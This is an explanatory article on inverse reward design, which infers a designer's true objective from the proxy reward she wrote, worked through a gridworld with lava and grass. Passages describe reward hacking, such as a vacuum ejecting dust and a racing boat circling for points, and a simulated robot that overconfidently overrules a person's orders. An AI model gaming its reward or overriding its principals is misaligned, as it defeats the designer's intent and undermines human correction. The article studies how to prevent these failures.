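# Inverse reward design: inferring the true objective from the reward a designer wrote

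## Treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

Inverse reward design is a method for estimating what a designer wanted from an artificial agent, starting from the reward function she wrote for it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can get into, and the agent normally acts to collect the highest total it can. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent instead treat the written function as one piece of evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

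"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and uses it to define a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and Rob drives in.

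Rob's planning works correctly throughout. A planner needs a reward for every patch of ground, so lava gets one whether or not anybody chose it. If the reward has an entry for lava that Alice left blank, the value is zero, which is higher than the value she gave grass. If the reward depends on a classifier that has only seen grass, dirt and targets, the classifier labels the lava as one of those more or less arbitrarily, and the lava gets the reward for that label. A robot that takes the reward literally cannot tell a zero that Alice meant from a zero she never noticed. The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a more ordinary example, in which a car drives too fast on snow because it optimises a reward written with clean roads in mind.

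### Environments, features and plans

The standard mathematical description of a situation like Rob's is a Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in (here, which cell of a map Rob occupies) and the actions open to the agent (a step north, south, east or west). For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of the possible next states, called the transitions. These depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. The description also includes a reward function and a horizon, the number of steps the agent has. Everything except the reward is the environment, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the world model. This separation matters for what follows because Alice writes only the reward.

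A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent visits in one complete run through the environment. Planning means searching for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. When the transitions involve no chance, as in the example below, this means finding the trajectory with the highest total reward.

Rewards could be any function of the states, but the 2017 paper keeps to a simple family. A feature is something about a state that might matter to the designer, such as whether the cell is grass. Add up each feature along a trajectory and the result is a list of feature counts: so many cells of dirt, so many of grass. A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds the products:

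r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ)

ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is its feature counts, w is the list of weights, and wᵀφ(ξ) is the sum of each feature count times its weight. A feature with a negative weight lowers the reward, and one with a weight of zero has no effect on it.

Suppose Rob can reach a target by a short route or a long one. Alice gives each cell of dirt a weight of −1, since every step takes time, and each cell of grass a weight of −3. Her weight for lava is 0 because she has not thought of it. Both routes end at the target, so any reward there adds the same amount to each and can be left out of the sum. Alice has in mind a training environment with a lawn, but Rob ends up in a test environment with lava in the lawn's place.

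| Environment | Route | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Total under Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Short, over the lawn | 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| Training | Long, by the path | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Test | Short, through the lava | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Test | Long, by the path | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

In training, Rob takes the path, as Alice hoped. With the same weights, Rob goes through the lava in the test environment, because crossing two cells of lava with no penalty gives a higher reward than crossing four extra cells of dirt. Any lava weight below −2 would have kept Rob on the path. Alice would have seen no difference during training if she had written such a weight, because neither route there crosses lava.

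### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The method infers Alice's wishes from her weights using Bayesian inference, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from the study of language that helps explain the procedure. A friend looks into a crate and reports that some of the apples are red. Most listeners conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would be literally true even if they all were.

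Suppose that before the friend speaks, a listener thinks it equally probable that all the apples are red and that only some are. These starting probabilities, 50% each, are the prior. The listener then considers how probable the friend's words would be in each case. If all the apples were red, she would normally say "all", so suppose she would say "some" one time in ten. If only some were red, suppose she would say "some" nine times in ten. These probabilities are the likelihoods. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior, which is 10% for an all-red crate and 90% for a mixed one. The listener's view shifted because the friend could have said "all", and usually would have if all the apples were red.

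If the friend could instead see only the top layer, which holds red apples either way, she would say "some" just as often whether or not the hidden apples were red. The likelihoods are equal, so the posterior stays at the prior of 50% each. What we can infer from the same sentence depends on what the speaker could see when she chose it.

Alice is in the friend's position. She based her reward on the training environment, just as the friend based the sentence on the visible part of the crate, and the training environment had no lava.

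### Whose limits are at issue

The idea that somebody has to choose a reward, and can choose it well or badly, predates the 2017 paper. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observed that reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, did not address where rewards come from. They treated the choice as a problem in its own right, that of finding which of a set of candidate reward functions leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness was their term for the measure of success, by analogy with evolution.

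They found that the best reward often differs from the measure of success. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Results peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow band around that value helped. Some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the animal neglected to eat.

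A reward that departs from the goal can serve the goal better than one that matches it, which Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed to the agent's limits. Their simulated bird hunted worms in three corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm never required looking more than eight steps ahead, and a bird that planned that far did as well with the plain reward of one per worm as with any other. When the bird planned fewer steps ahead, a bonus for doing things it had not done recently made it explore systematically. At some depths, a bird with this bonus matched or beat one that looked two steps further but had only the plain reward. At depth zero, the bird moved at random and no reward could help it.

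In this line of work, the designer knows what counts as success and can test thousands of candidate rewards against it in simulation, so any difference between the reward she picks and her goal is deliberate. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward can then never do worse than the fitness-based one, since the fitness-based one is always among the candidates.

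Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the reward design problem but move the limitation to the designer, who makes mistakes. The true reward, which represents what she wants, takes the place of fitness. She expects the robot to work in the training environment, so from the rewards she could write, she picks a proxy reward meant to make a robot that optimises it there do well by the true reward. She solves this problem only approximately, and for an environment that may not be the one where the robot ends up. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the proxy and the environment she wrote it for. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, which is presumably why she can't just be asked to state it.

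### The central assumption

Inferring the true reward from a proxy, the reward a designer wrote, requires a model of how designers choose proxies. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces when optimised in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The proxy need not resemble the true reward, so the assumption also fits a designer who adds a thirst penalty because it helps a short-sighted animal. The assumption concerns only the environment the designer had in mind.

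Alice's proxy sends Rob along the path in training. Suppose her true weight for lava is −10, 0 or +5, and her other true weights are as she wrote them. In all three cases the path is worth −6 to her and the lawn route −8, because neither route crosses lava. She would therefore have been equally likely to write this proxy in each case, so Rob's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. If her true weight for grass were 0, however, the lawn route would be worth −2 to her and the path −6, and she would be unlikely to write a proxy that sends Rob along the longer path. The written reward is therefore informative about grass but not about lava.

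The more usual view, built into most software, is that the written reward defines the goal. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) calls this the standard model of AI, in which a system optimises a fixed objective that it knows. He argues that the model becomes untenable in real applications because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. A literal agent, one that follows this model, is as sure that Alice values lava at zero as that she values grass at −3. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete statement of a person's preferences makes that person worse off without limit.

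Treating the written reward as evidence lets a robot second-guess its instructions, but only within limits set by the training environment. Suppose the map Alice had in mind had contained the lava shortcut and she had still given lava a weight of zero. Optimising her proxy would then have sent Rob through lava there, and a designer who hated lava would be unlikely to write such a reward. The same weights would now be evidence that lava is acceptable. The inference therefore depends on the robot correctly identifying what the designer considered. It will read an oversight as permission if it wrongly assumes she had lava in mind, and doubt an instruction she meant if it wrongly assumes she did not.

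The inference also does not teach Rob that lava is bad. A weight of +5 remains as plausible as −10, unless the prior already favors one of them. Rob stays out of the lava because of a separate decision to plan cautiously and prefer routes that are acceptable under all the weights that remain plausible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for safety problems, describes the combination of inference and cautious planning as a risk-averse policy that takes over when the stated reward is ambiguous, and calls its results on toy problems promising. That seems a fair description of the evidence at the time.

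### Side effects and reward hacking

The method targets two kinds of failure that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a year earlier.

A negative side effect occurs when the designer rewards one task but leaves out other things she cares about, and the agent damages them while doing the task. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path. Rob's drive through the lava is another example. So is the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family.

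Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more, or a boat in a racing game circles in place gathering points and never wins the race.

Amodei and colleagues had already suggested addressing side effects by making the agent uncertain about the reward, with a prior under which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. They noted that it is hard to choose the baseline from which to measure change. Inverse reward design doesn't need such a baseline to form its uncertainty, because the training environment determines which reward weights are in doubt. It does need one for planning, when the robot must have a reference point for comparing rewards.

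The same inference also applies to reward hacking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a robot that has two sensors. In training, both sensors identify every terrain correctly, so a reward based on either sensor or a mixture of the two produces the same behaviour. At deployment, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. An agent that takes the written reward literally heads for the lava if that reward relies on the fooled sensor. A robot that infers the intended reward has no evidence favouring either sensor, and if it plans cautiously, it goes to the target that both sensors identify.

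Inverse reward design covers hacks that first become possible after the designer has finished writing the reward, but not loopholes that already existed in the training environment. If the vacuum cleaner could already eject its dust there, then under the central assumption the written reward is evidence that the designer wanted it to eject dust. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the robot assumes the designer is.

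## What must be specified before inferring anything

Alice's written reward is evidence of what she wants only once we have specified what else she might have wanted, which environment she had in mind and what other rewards she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalize this in two stages. The first is the designer's problem of choosing a proxy, which has four parts: her true reward r*, the training environment M̃, the set R̃ of proxies she could write, and a model π of how the robot will behave when given a particular proxy.

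Inverse reward design starts from the other end. The robot has the designer's answer but not her true reward, and the problem consists of five things:

⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩

R is the set of candidate true rewards, and r̃ is the proxy the designer wrote. M̃, R̃ and π are as before. The definition assumes that r* lies in R and that r̃ is an approximate solution to the designer's problem. The goal is to recover r*, or in the Bayesian version to compute the posterior P(r* | r̃, M̃). The Bayesian version also needs two inputs that are not in the list. One is a prior over R, and the other is a number β, part of the likelihood, for how reliably the designer picks good proxies.

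Only r̃ comes from the designer. The modeller, meaning whoever sets up the inference, has to choose everything else.

### The running example

A slightly simplified version of Alice's map shows what each choice does. Every step now has a penalty of 1 on any ground, plus the weight for grass or lava if the cell has either. A grass cell still has a penalty of 3, with 1 for the step and 2 for the grass. A lava cell with a weight of 0 used to have no penalty and now has a penalty of 1, like a dirt cell.

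The grass weight can be 0, −2 or −5 and the lava weight can be +10, 0 or −10, which gives nine possible rewards. Each of the nine could be Alice's true reward, with a prior probability of 1/9, and each is also a proxy she could have written. The training map has two routes to the target. The short one takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the long one takes 6 steps, none on grass. Rob takes the route with the higher total reward under its proxy. Alice writes a grass weight of −2 and a lava weight of 0.

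| Grass weight in the proxy | Short route | Long route | Rob takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | Short |
| −2 | −8 | −6 | Long |
| −5 | −14 | −6 | Long |

The lava weight does not affect any of these totals, because neither route crosses lava. So the nine proxies Alice could choose from produce only two behaviours. Three send Rob over the lawn, and six send Rob the long way round.

### The candidate true rewards

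The robot can infer only rewards in the set R, so if nothing in R is close to the true reward, no amount of evidence will lead the robot close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives each cell of the map only as an RGB value, the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. They expect that no linear reward on those three numbers would represent the true reward well.

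The maps draw the target in yellow, grass in green and lava in red. With pure colours, lava is (1, 0, 0), grass is (0, 1, 0) and the target is (1, 1, 0), since yellow is red plus green. Any reward that is a weighted sum of the colour values therefore gives the target a value equal to lava's plus grass's. Alice wants the target above zero, grass a little below it and lava far below it, which no choice of weights can produce. The posterior will not reveal this problem, because its probabilities add up to one even when every candidate is wrong, so the least bad candidate ends up looking likely.

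Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a related failure, in which the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has random values for ten features, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. She usually orders a good action but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from her orders so far and takes the action that this estimate ranks highest, even if that means disobeying her.

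Irrelevant extra features did little harm, and the robot still earned more reward than one that simply followed orders. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could earn less than one that always obeyed. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* follows the same simulation for 100 rounds. By then, the robot with extra features did as well as it would have with the correct list, but the robot with missing features was still wrongly overruling the person. Hadfield-Menell describes such a robot as "overly confident". Giving it more orders doesn't correct this, because it explains each order with the features it has.

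Those orders came from a simulated person, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* reports a similar result for written rewards. In one experiment, the simulated designer's true reward depended on products of features as well as on the features themselves. When inference used a linear reward model, the posterior settled on a narrow range of candidate rewards, but the robot did badly in new environments.

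Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few. In Alice's case, this means the modeller includes a weight for lava even though the training map has none. But nobody thought of lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a robot that has no lava feature and works from raw observations.

Milli and colleagues also gave their robot a way to detect missing features. If the model has the right features, an estimate based on a single order should nearly always agree with that order. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If the agreement is poor, it keeps obeying. In their simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

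The check does not work for a single written reward. In training, Rob by construction behaves optimally under the proxy Alice wrote, and in the running example that proxy is one of the candidates. At least one candidate therefore always fits her choice perfectly, no matter how much the set leaves out.

### The prior

The prior matters most for features that the training environment lacks. In the running example, a route is worth this much to Alice:

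−(steps) + (grass weight × cells of grass) + (lava weight × cells of lava)

The training map has no lava, so the last term is always zero. The likelihoods are therefore equal for all three lava weights, and the probability of each weight stays at its prior of one third. *Active Inverse Reward Design* lists this among the limitations of both the original method and its own.

The result depends on a prior in which the two weights are unrelated. If a modeller thought that people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, they could build that into the prior, and Alice's grass weight would then shift the odds on lava. But the shift would come from the modeller's belief, since Alice's reward contains no information about lava.

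This gives the modeller a lot of power over what Rob does. On the test map from the previous section, lava replaces the lawn and the short route crosses two cells of it. The uniform prior has an average lava weight of 0, so a robot that plans for the average values the short route at −4 and the long one at −6. It drives into the lava, as a literal agent would. If the prior instead gave 60% to −10, 30% to 0 and 10% to +10, the average lava weight would be −5, the short route would be worth −14 on average, and the robot would go round. A robot that plans for the worst case stays out if at least one candidate makes lava bad enough. If the modeller had allowed only 0 and +10 for lava, even this robot would have driven in.

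In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell said that the original work used a Gaussian prior, a symmetric bell curve, out of laziness. He thought a prior that gave extreme failures more probability would be more appropriate. Filan pointed out that making both tails heavier would not help, since it would also make extremely good outcomes more probable. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the low tail should be heavy, but added that the modeller is then adjusting the mathematics to get the behaviour she wants, and that it may be easier to change the planner's objective directly. A modeller who knows, for example, that unfamiliar things damage robots more often than they help them still has good reason to put that in the prior.

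### The training environment

The modeller can get the training environment wrong by including situations the designer never considered or by leaving out situations she did consider.

Suppose the modeller adds to Alice's training map a third route she never pictured, 4 steps long with 2 of them on lava. Under her proxy this route totals −4, which beats the long route at −6 and the lawn at −8, so the modeller concludes that Alice chose a reward that sends Rob through lava. If her true lava weight were −10, that trip would be worth −24 to her, and she could have kept Rob on the path by writing −10 for lava. A competent designer would hardly ever choose the proxy instead, so the posterior gives −10 almost no probability. The two remaining weights, 0 and +10, both make the lava route the best one on the test map. Rob drives into the lava even with cautious planning, because no likely candidate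 weight makes lava bad.

Now suppose that Alice doesn't mind the lawn and writes a grass weight of 0. Rob crosses the lawn in training and she is satisfied. That is good evidence against a true weight of −5, because crossing would then be worth −14 to her and taking the path −6. If the modeller leaves the lawn off the training map, this evidence is lost and each of the three possible grass weights keeps its probability of one third. A cautious Rob then detours around every lawn, even though Alice doesn't mind it crossing them.

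Needless detours are easier to notice than false confidence. They are visible from the first day, and the modeller can trace them to a gap in the map. False confidence looks like normal operation until the robot reaches something nobody thought about. When it is unclear whether the designer considered something, it is therefore safer to leave it out of the map, although leaving out too much will make the robot unsure about everything.

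In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gave two ways to read "the environment the designer had in mind". It can be the environment in which the developers tested the robot. The modeller then has a record of it and assumes that the developers kept adjusting the reward until the robot behaved well there. It can also be the environment the designer imagined, which somebody has to estimate. He compared this to an employee who misinterprets some instructions because they don't know what circumstances their employer was picturing.

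The training environment can also be a set of environments. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a company that wants to sell household robots builds a warehouse full of mock-up homes, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. Formally, this is still one environment, with a starting state drawn at random from the set.

More maps can settle questions that a single map leaves open. On Alice's training map, the long route is best for her whether her true grass weight is −2 or −5. Suppose she had also watched Rob on a map where crossing a single cell of grass shortens the trip from 8 steps to 4. Under her proxy, the crossing has a total of −6 and the detour −8, so Rob crosses. If her true weight were −5, the crossing would be worth −9 to her and she would want the detour. Being content with Rob's behaviour on both maps would therefore be evidence for −2 over −5.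 (The running example keeps to the original map.)

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each of N training environments. Its inference assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the modeller can multiply the likelihoods together. Using several proxies might also restore the warning sign that a single proxy can't provide. If there is no candidate reward under which the robot's behaviour is good in every environment, the set of candidates is probably incomplete.

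The model still leaves out the information in the designer's choice of test environment. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that developers tend to choose environments that bring out what they think is important. The formal problem takes M̃ as given, so the robot learns nothing from Alice's choice of a map with a lawn. Hadfield-Menell also noted that a designer who realises something is missing from the development environment would do best to add it.

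### The proxies the designer could have written

R̃ is the set of proxies Alice could have chosen, just as the friend at the crate could have said "all" as well as "some". If her only options had been proxies with a grass weight of −2 or −5, all of them would have sent Rob the long way round. Rob would then have learned nothing about grass from her choice, and the probability of a true grass weight of 0 would still be one third.

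The mix of proxies matters as well as the range. Six of the nine proxies in the full set lead to the long route, so a designer who picked at random would get that behaviour two times in three. If more of the available proxies led over the lawn, her choice of one that leads to the long route would be stronger evidence that she wanted that route. If a modeller fills R̃ with variants that produce the same behaviour as the observed proxy, the posterior will hardly move from the prior.

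In the running example, R̃ and R are the same nine rewards only for convenience. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the two sets don't have to match. R̃ should contain rewards a person can reasonably write, such as weights on a few features she understands. R should contain rewards she might want, which can be far more complicated. In that paper the proxies are linear, while R can be any set of rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible. In one experiment, the simulated designer answered questions only about linear rewards, and the method still inferred a true reward with hundreds of feature-interaction terms.

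That works because the inference depends on the behaviour a proxy produces, not on the proxy's form. A designer who approves of a certain route has given evidence about every reward in R that scores the route highly. R̃ can also be small, because many rewards lead to the same best behaviour. The same researchers could therefore draw a pool of 100 proxies at random, expecting it to cover most of the possible behaviours, and use it to update beliefs over a million candidate true rewards.

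### How the designer expects the robot to behave

The model π gives the probability of each trajectory the robot might take in M̃ when it has a particular proxy reward. It represents how the designer expects the robot to behave, which may differ from how the deployed robot plans. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell notes that π could in principle be any mapping from proxies to behaviour, and that the choice of mapping defines what it means for a robot to have a certain reward.

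Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot as a noisy planner, which prefers trajectories with a high total but does not always take the best one:

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃ᵀφ(ξ))

The probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to e raised to its total reward under the proxy weights w̃. With Alice's proxy, the long route has a total reward of −6 and the short one −8, so the long route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Rob would take the long route about 88% of the time and cross the lawn the other 12%.

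"Inverse Reward Design" models the robot as a noisy planner because the designer sees the robot as approximately optimal. This also has a practical advantage, since the noisy planner's average behaviour changes smoothly with the proxy's weights, whereas a tiny change in the proxy can switch a perfect planner from one route to another. The formula comes from work by Ziebart and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour, and using it here allows one of the approximations described later.

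The choice of planner affects what the modeller can conclude from a proxy. For a perfect planner, grass weights of −2 and −5 are equivalent on Alice's map, since both produce the long route every time. For the noisy planner, changing the weight from −2 to −5 cuts the chance of crossing the lawn from 12% to about 1 in 3,000. A designer who expects a noisy robot may therefore exaggerate her dislike of grass to keep the robot off it. A modeller who wrongly assumed a perfect planner would expect the exaggeration to make no difference to the robot's behaviour.

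The simulated animals described earlier did better with a penalty for thirst or a bonus for novelty, although their designers cared about neither. If the robot in development planned only a few steps ahead, its proxy may include similar terms to help it. The modeller needs a π that describes that short-sighted robot, because a far-sighted planner with the same proxy might pursue the bonus and produce behaviour the designer never saw. The modeller would then infer that she wanted that behaviour.

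The running example uses a perfect planner, so that each proxy leads to exactly one route and the numbers stay simple.

### The proxy the designer wrote

The last item, r̃, is easy to copy down, but the modeller has to choose which version to record, because designers usually go through several. The method assumes that the proxy approximately solves the designer's problem, and an early draft may not. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes a shopper, also called Alice, setting up an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover. Her first reward penalises only price, so the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 direct one. She then adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and the agent picks the direct flight. A modeller who recorded the first draft would have misleading evidence that she doesn't mind layovers.

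With a perfect planner, the exact numbers in Alice's final proxy affect the inference only through the behaviour they produce. The inference uses the feature counts of that behaviour in the training environment, φ̃, which in the running example are 6 steps, 0 cells of grass and 0 cells of lava. Any of the six proxies that lead to the long route would therefore give the same posterior as the one Alice wrote. Rob would have learned the same thing even if she had carelessly entered +10 for lava.

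## The likelihood of a proxy, given a true reward

After making these choices, the modeller still needs the likelihood, which is the probability that Alice would write her proxy if a given candidate were her true reward. The central assumption ranks proxies by the behaviour they produce in training, but it doesn't specify how much more likely Alice is to write a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for this, and most of the method's useful or odd properties follow from it.

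### From a proxy to a probability

Take Alice's proxy, whose weights w̃ are −1 per step, −2 per cell of grass and 0 per cell of lava. The first step is to plan with these weights in the training environment and record the feature counts of the resulting behaviour. A noisy robot does not always take the same route, so the general recipe records the expected counts, which are the average over routes weighted by their probabilities:

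φ̃ = E[φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)]

E[…] is an expected value. The part after the bar means that the trajectory ξ comes from the robot model π when the robot has the proxy w̃ in the training environment M̃. In the running example, Rob plans perfectly, so φ̃ contains the long route's counts of 6 steps, 0 cells of grass and 0 cells of lava.

The second step is to score these counts with w*, a candidate for Alice's true weights. If her true weights are −1, −5 and −10, the long route is worth w*ᵀφ̃ = −6 to her. The proxy weights affect this score only by determining which route Rob takes.

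The third step multiplies the score by β and raises e to the result, which gives a positive number that grows with the score. The fourth step divides this number by the sum of the corresponding numbers for all the proxies Alice could have written, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The 2017 paper gives the first three steps as its equation (1):

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])  (1)

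The left side is the probability that a designer with true weights w*, thinking of the environment M̃, writes the proxy w̃. The ∝ means "proportional to", because we have not yet divided the right side by its normalizing constant. Since w* is the same for every trajectory, we can move it outside the expectation, and the right side becomes exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

Equation (2) adds the division and turns the formula around with Bayes' rule, so that it gives the probability of a true reward:

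P(w = w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w),  where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃) dw̃  (2)

Here w is any candidate, P(w) is its prior probability, and the left side is the posterior probability that w is the true reward. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood. Z̃(w) is the normalising constant. The integral is the continuous version of a sum over all the proxies, so with nine proxies it is a sum of nine terms.

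In the numerator of this equation, φ̃ means the counts that Alice's own proxy produces, but inside the integral it means the counts for the proxy being integrated over. Each term of the integral therefore requires planning with a different reward. This is easy with nine proxies and two routes, but in larger problems the modeller has to approximate the integral.

Equation (2) uses ∝ because it omits a second constant, which makes the posterior sum to one. This constant is the same for every candidate, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that computing it requires no further planning. Z̃(w) differs between candidates, so dropping it would change the posterior.

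The 2017 paper has a misprint in its robot model that matters for anyone implementing the method. It prints π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)), but the exponent should use the proxy weights w̃. If w meant the true weights, the robot would behave the same way under every proxy, so all nine proxies would have the same φ̃ and a probability of 1/9, and the posterior would equal the prior. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* repeats the misprint, although it defines φ̃ using a robot that follows w̃. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* confirms the correction, since its version of the formula uses the trajectory that is best under the proxy.

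### The running example at β = 1

Six of the nine proxies send Rob the long way round and three send him over the lawn. If Alice's true grass weight is −2, the long route is worth −6 to her and the short one −8, so each long-route proxy scores e⁻⁶ and each lawn proxy scores e⁻⁸. The normalising constant is 6e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0159. Alice wrote one of the long-route proxies, so its likelihood is e⁻⁶ / 0.0159 ≈ 0.156. The same calculation for all three grass weights gives the following.

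| True grass weight | Long route | Short route | Z̃ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.0698 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| −2 | −6 | −8 | 0.0159 | 0.156 | 0.436 |
| −5 | −6 | −14 | 0.0149 | 0.167 | 0.465 |

The prior gave each grass weight a probability of one third, so the last column is each likelihood divided by the sum of the three. The lava weight isn't used in the calculation, so its three values stay at one third each, and each of the nine candidates has a third of the probability of its grass weight. For example, a true reward with −5 for grass and −10 for lava has a posterior of 0.155.

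Rob now has good reason to think that Alice dislikes grass, but he can't be certain. If she didn't mind grass, she would still write a proxy that leads to the long route about 21% of the time, because most of the available proxies do that and the detour lowers her reward by only 2.

### How reliable the designer is

The number β sets how strongly Alice's choice depends on the quality of the outcome. As β goes from zero to infinity, the model moves from completely random choice to choice that is always optimal (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). In the running example, β affects the posterior as follows.

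| β | Grass 0 | Grass −2 | Grass −5 | Chance that a designer whose true grass weight is −2 sends Rob over the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 0.380 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.436 | 0.465 | 6% |
| 5 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002% |

At β = 0.1, Alice is nearly guessing, so her proxy hardly changes Rob's beliefs. At β = 5, that one written reward lowers the probability that she doesn't mind grass to about 1 in 22,000. If she had written it carelessly, Rob would be almost certain of something false.

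When β is very large, the likelihood works like a constraint. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback, including proxy rewards, as choices from a set of options, and show that a highly rational person's choice rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. For Alice, the long route has to be worth at least as much as the short one, so −6 ≥ −4 + 2g, where g is the true grass weight, which gives g ≤ −1. The posterior does slightly more than rule out values of g, because the likelihood differs among those that pass. At g = −1 the two routes tie, so all nine proxies are equally good and Alice would write this one with probability 1/9. At −2 or −5 she would choose among only the six good ones, so the probability is 1/6.

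The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. In equation (2) β always multiplies w, so doubling every true weight has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. One unit of reward here is the penalty for one step. With β = 1, a proxy whose behaviour is worth one more unit to Alice is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. If rewards were recorded in tenths of a step, β would have to be 0.1 to give the same model of Alice.

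One way to choose a sensible β is to ask how much reward a designer usually loses through her mistakes. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula for a person whose choices fall short of the best by some average amount, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. If Alice's true grass weight is −2, she loses 2 by sending Rob over the lawn. Averaged over the proxies she might write, she loses 0.67 at β = 0, 0.58 at β = 0.1 and 0.13 at β = 1. A modeller who has seen Alice design rewards before may have some sense of which average loss is realistic, but probably not of which β is.

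Many formulas make better proxies more likely, so the choice of an exponential needs its own justification. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from a strengthened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. For options A, B and C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The value difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so adding differences must multiply odds. If better options must also be more probable, only an exponential function meets these requirements.

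Pitis offers this as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, so the argument doesn't show that people design rewards this way. Other models of fallible choice are also plausible, such as a random-utility model, in which a person judges each option's value with some random error and picks whichever seems best. Only tests with real designers can settle how well the exponential formula describes them.

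### Why the score needs a normalising constant

Without Z̃(w), equation (2) would score each candidate by how good Alice's behaviour looks under it, without comparing that behaviour to her alternatives. In the running example, every candidate would score e⁻⁶, so the posterior would equal the prior and Rob would learn nothing about grass.

Omitting the normalising constant usually has a worse result than that. Suppose the reward also had a weight for reaching the target, which could be 0 or 10. Both routes end at the target, so Alice's choice between them gives Rob no information about this weight. Without the constant, a weight of 10 multiplies the long route's score by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Rob would be nearly certain that the target is worth 10 to Alice, and if the modeller had allowed 100, he would be certain that it is worth 100. With the constant, the same factor multiplies all nine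 terms in the denominator and cancels, so the two target weights stay equally probable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the normalising constant as a calibration, since it measures how good the behaviour from all the available proxies would be under a candidate true reward. A candidate that raises the value of all behaviour by the same amount therefore doesn't make the chosen proxy more likely.

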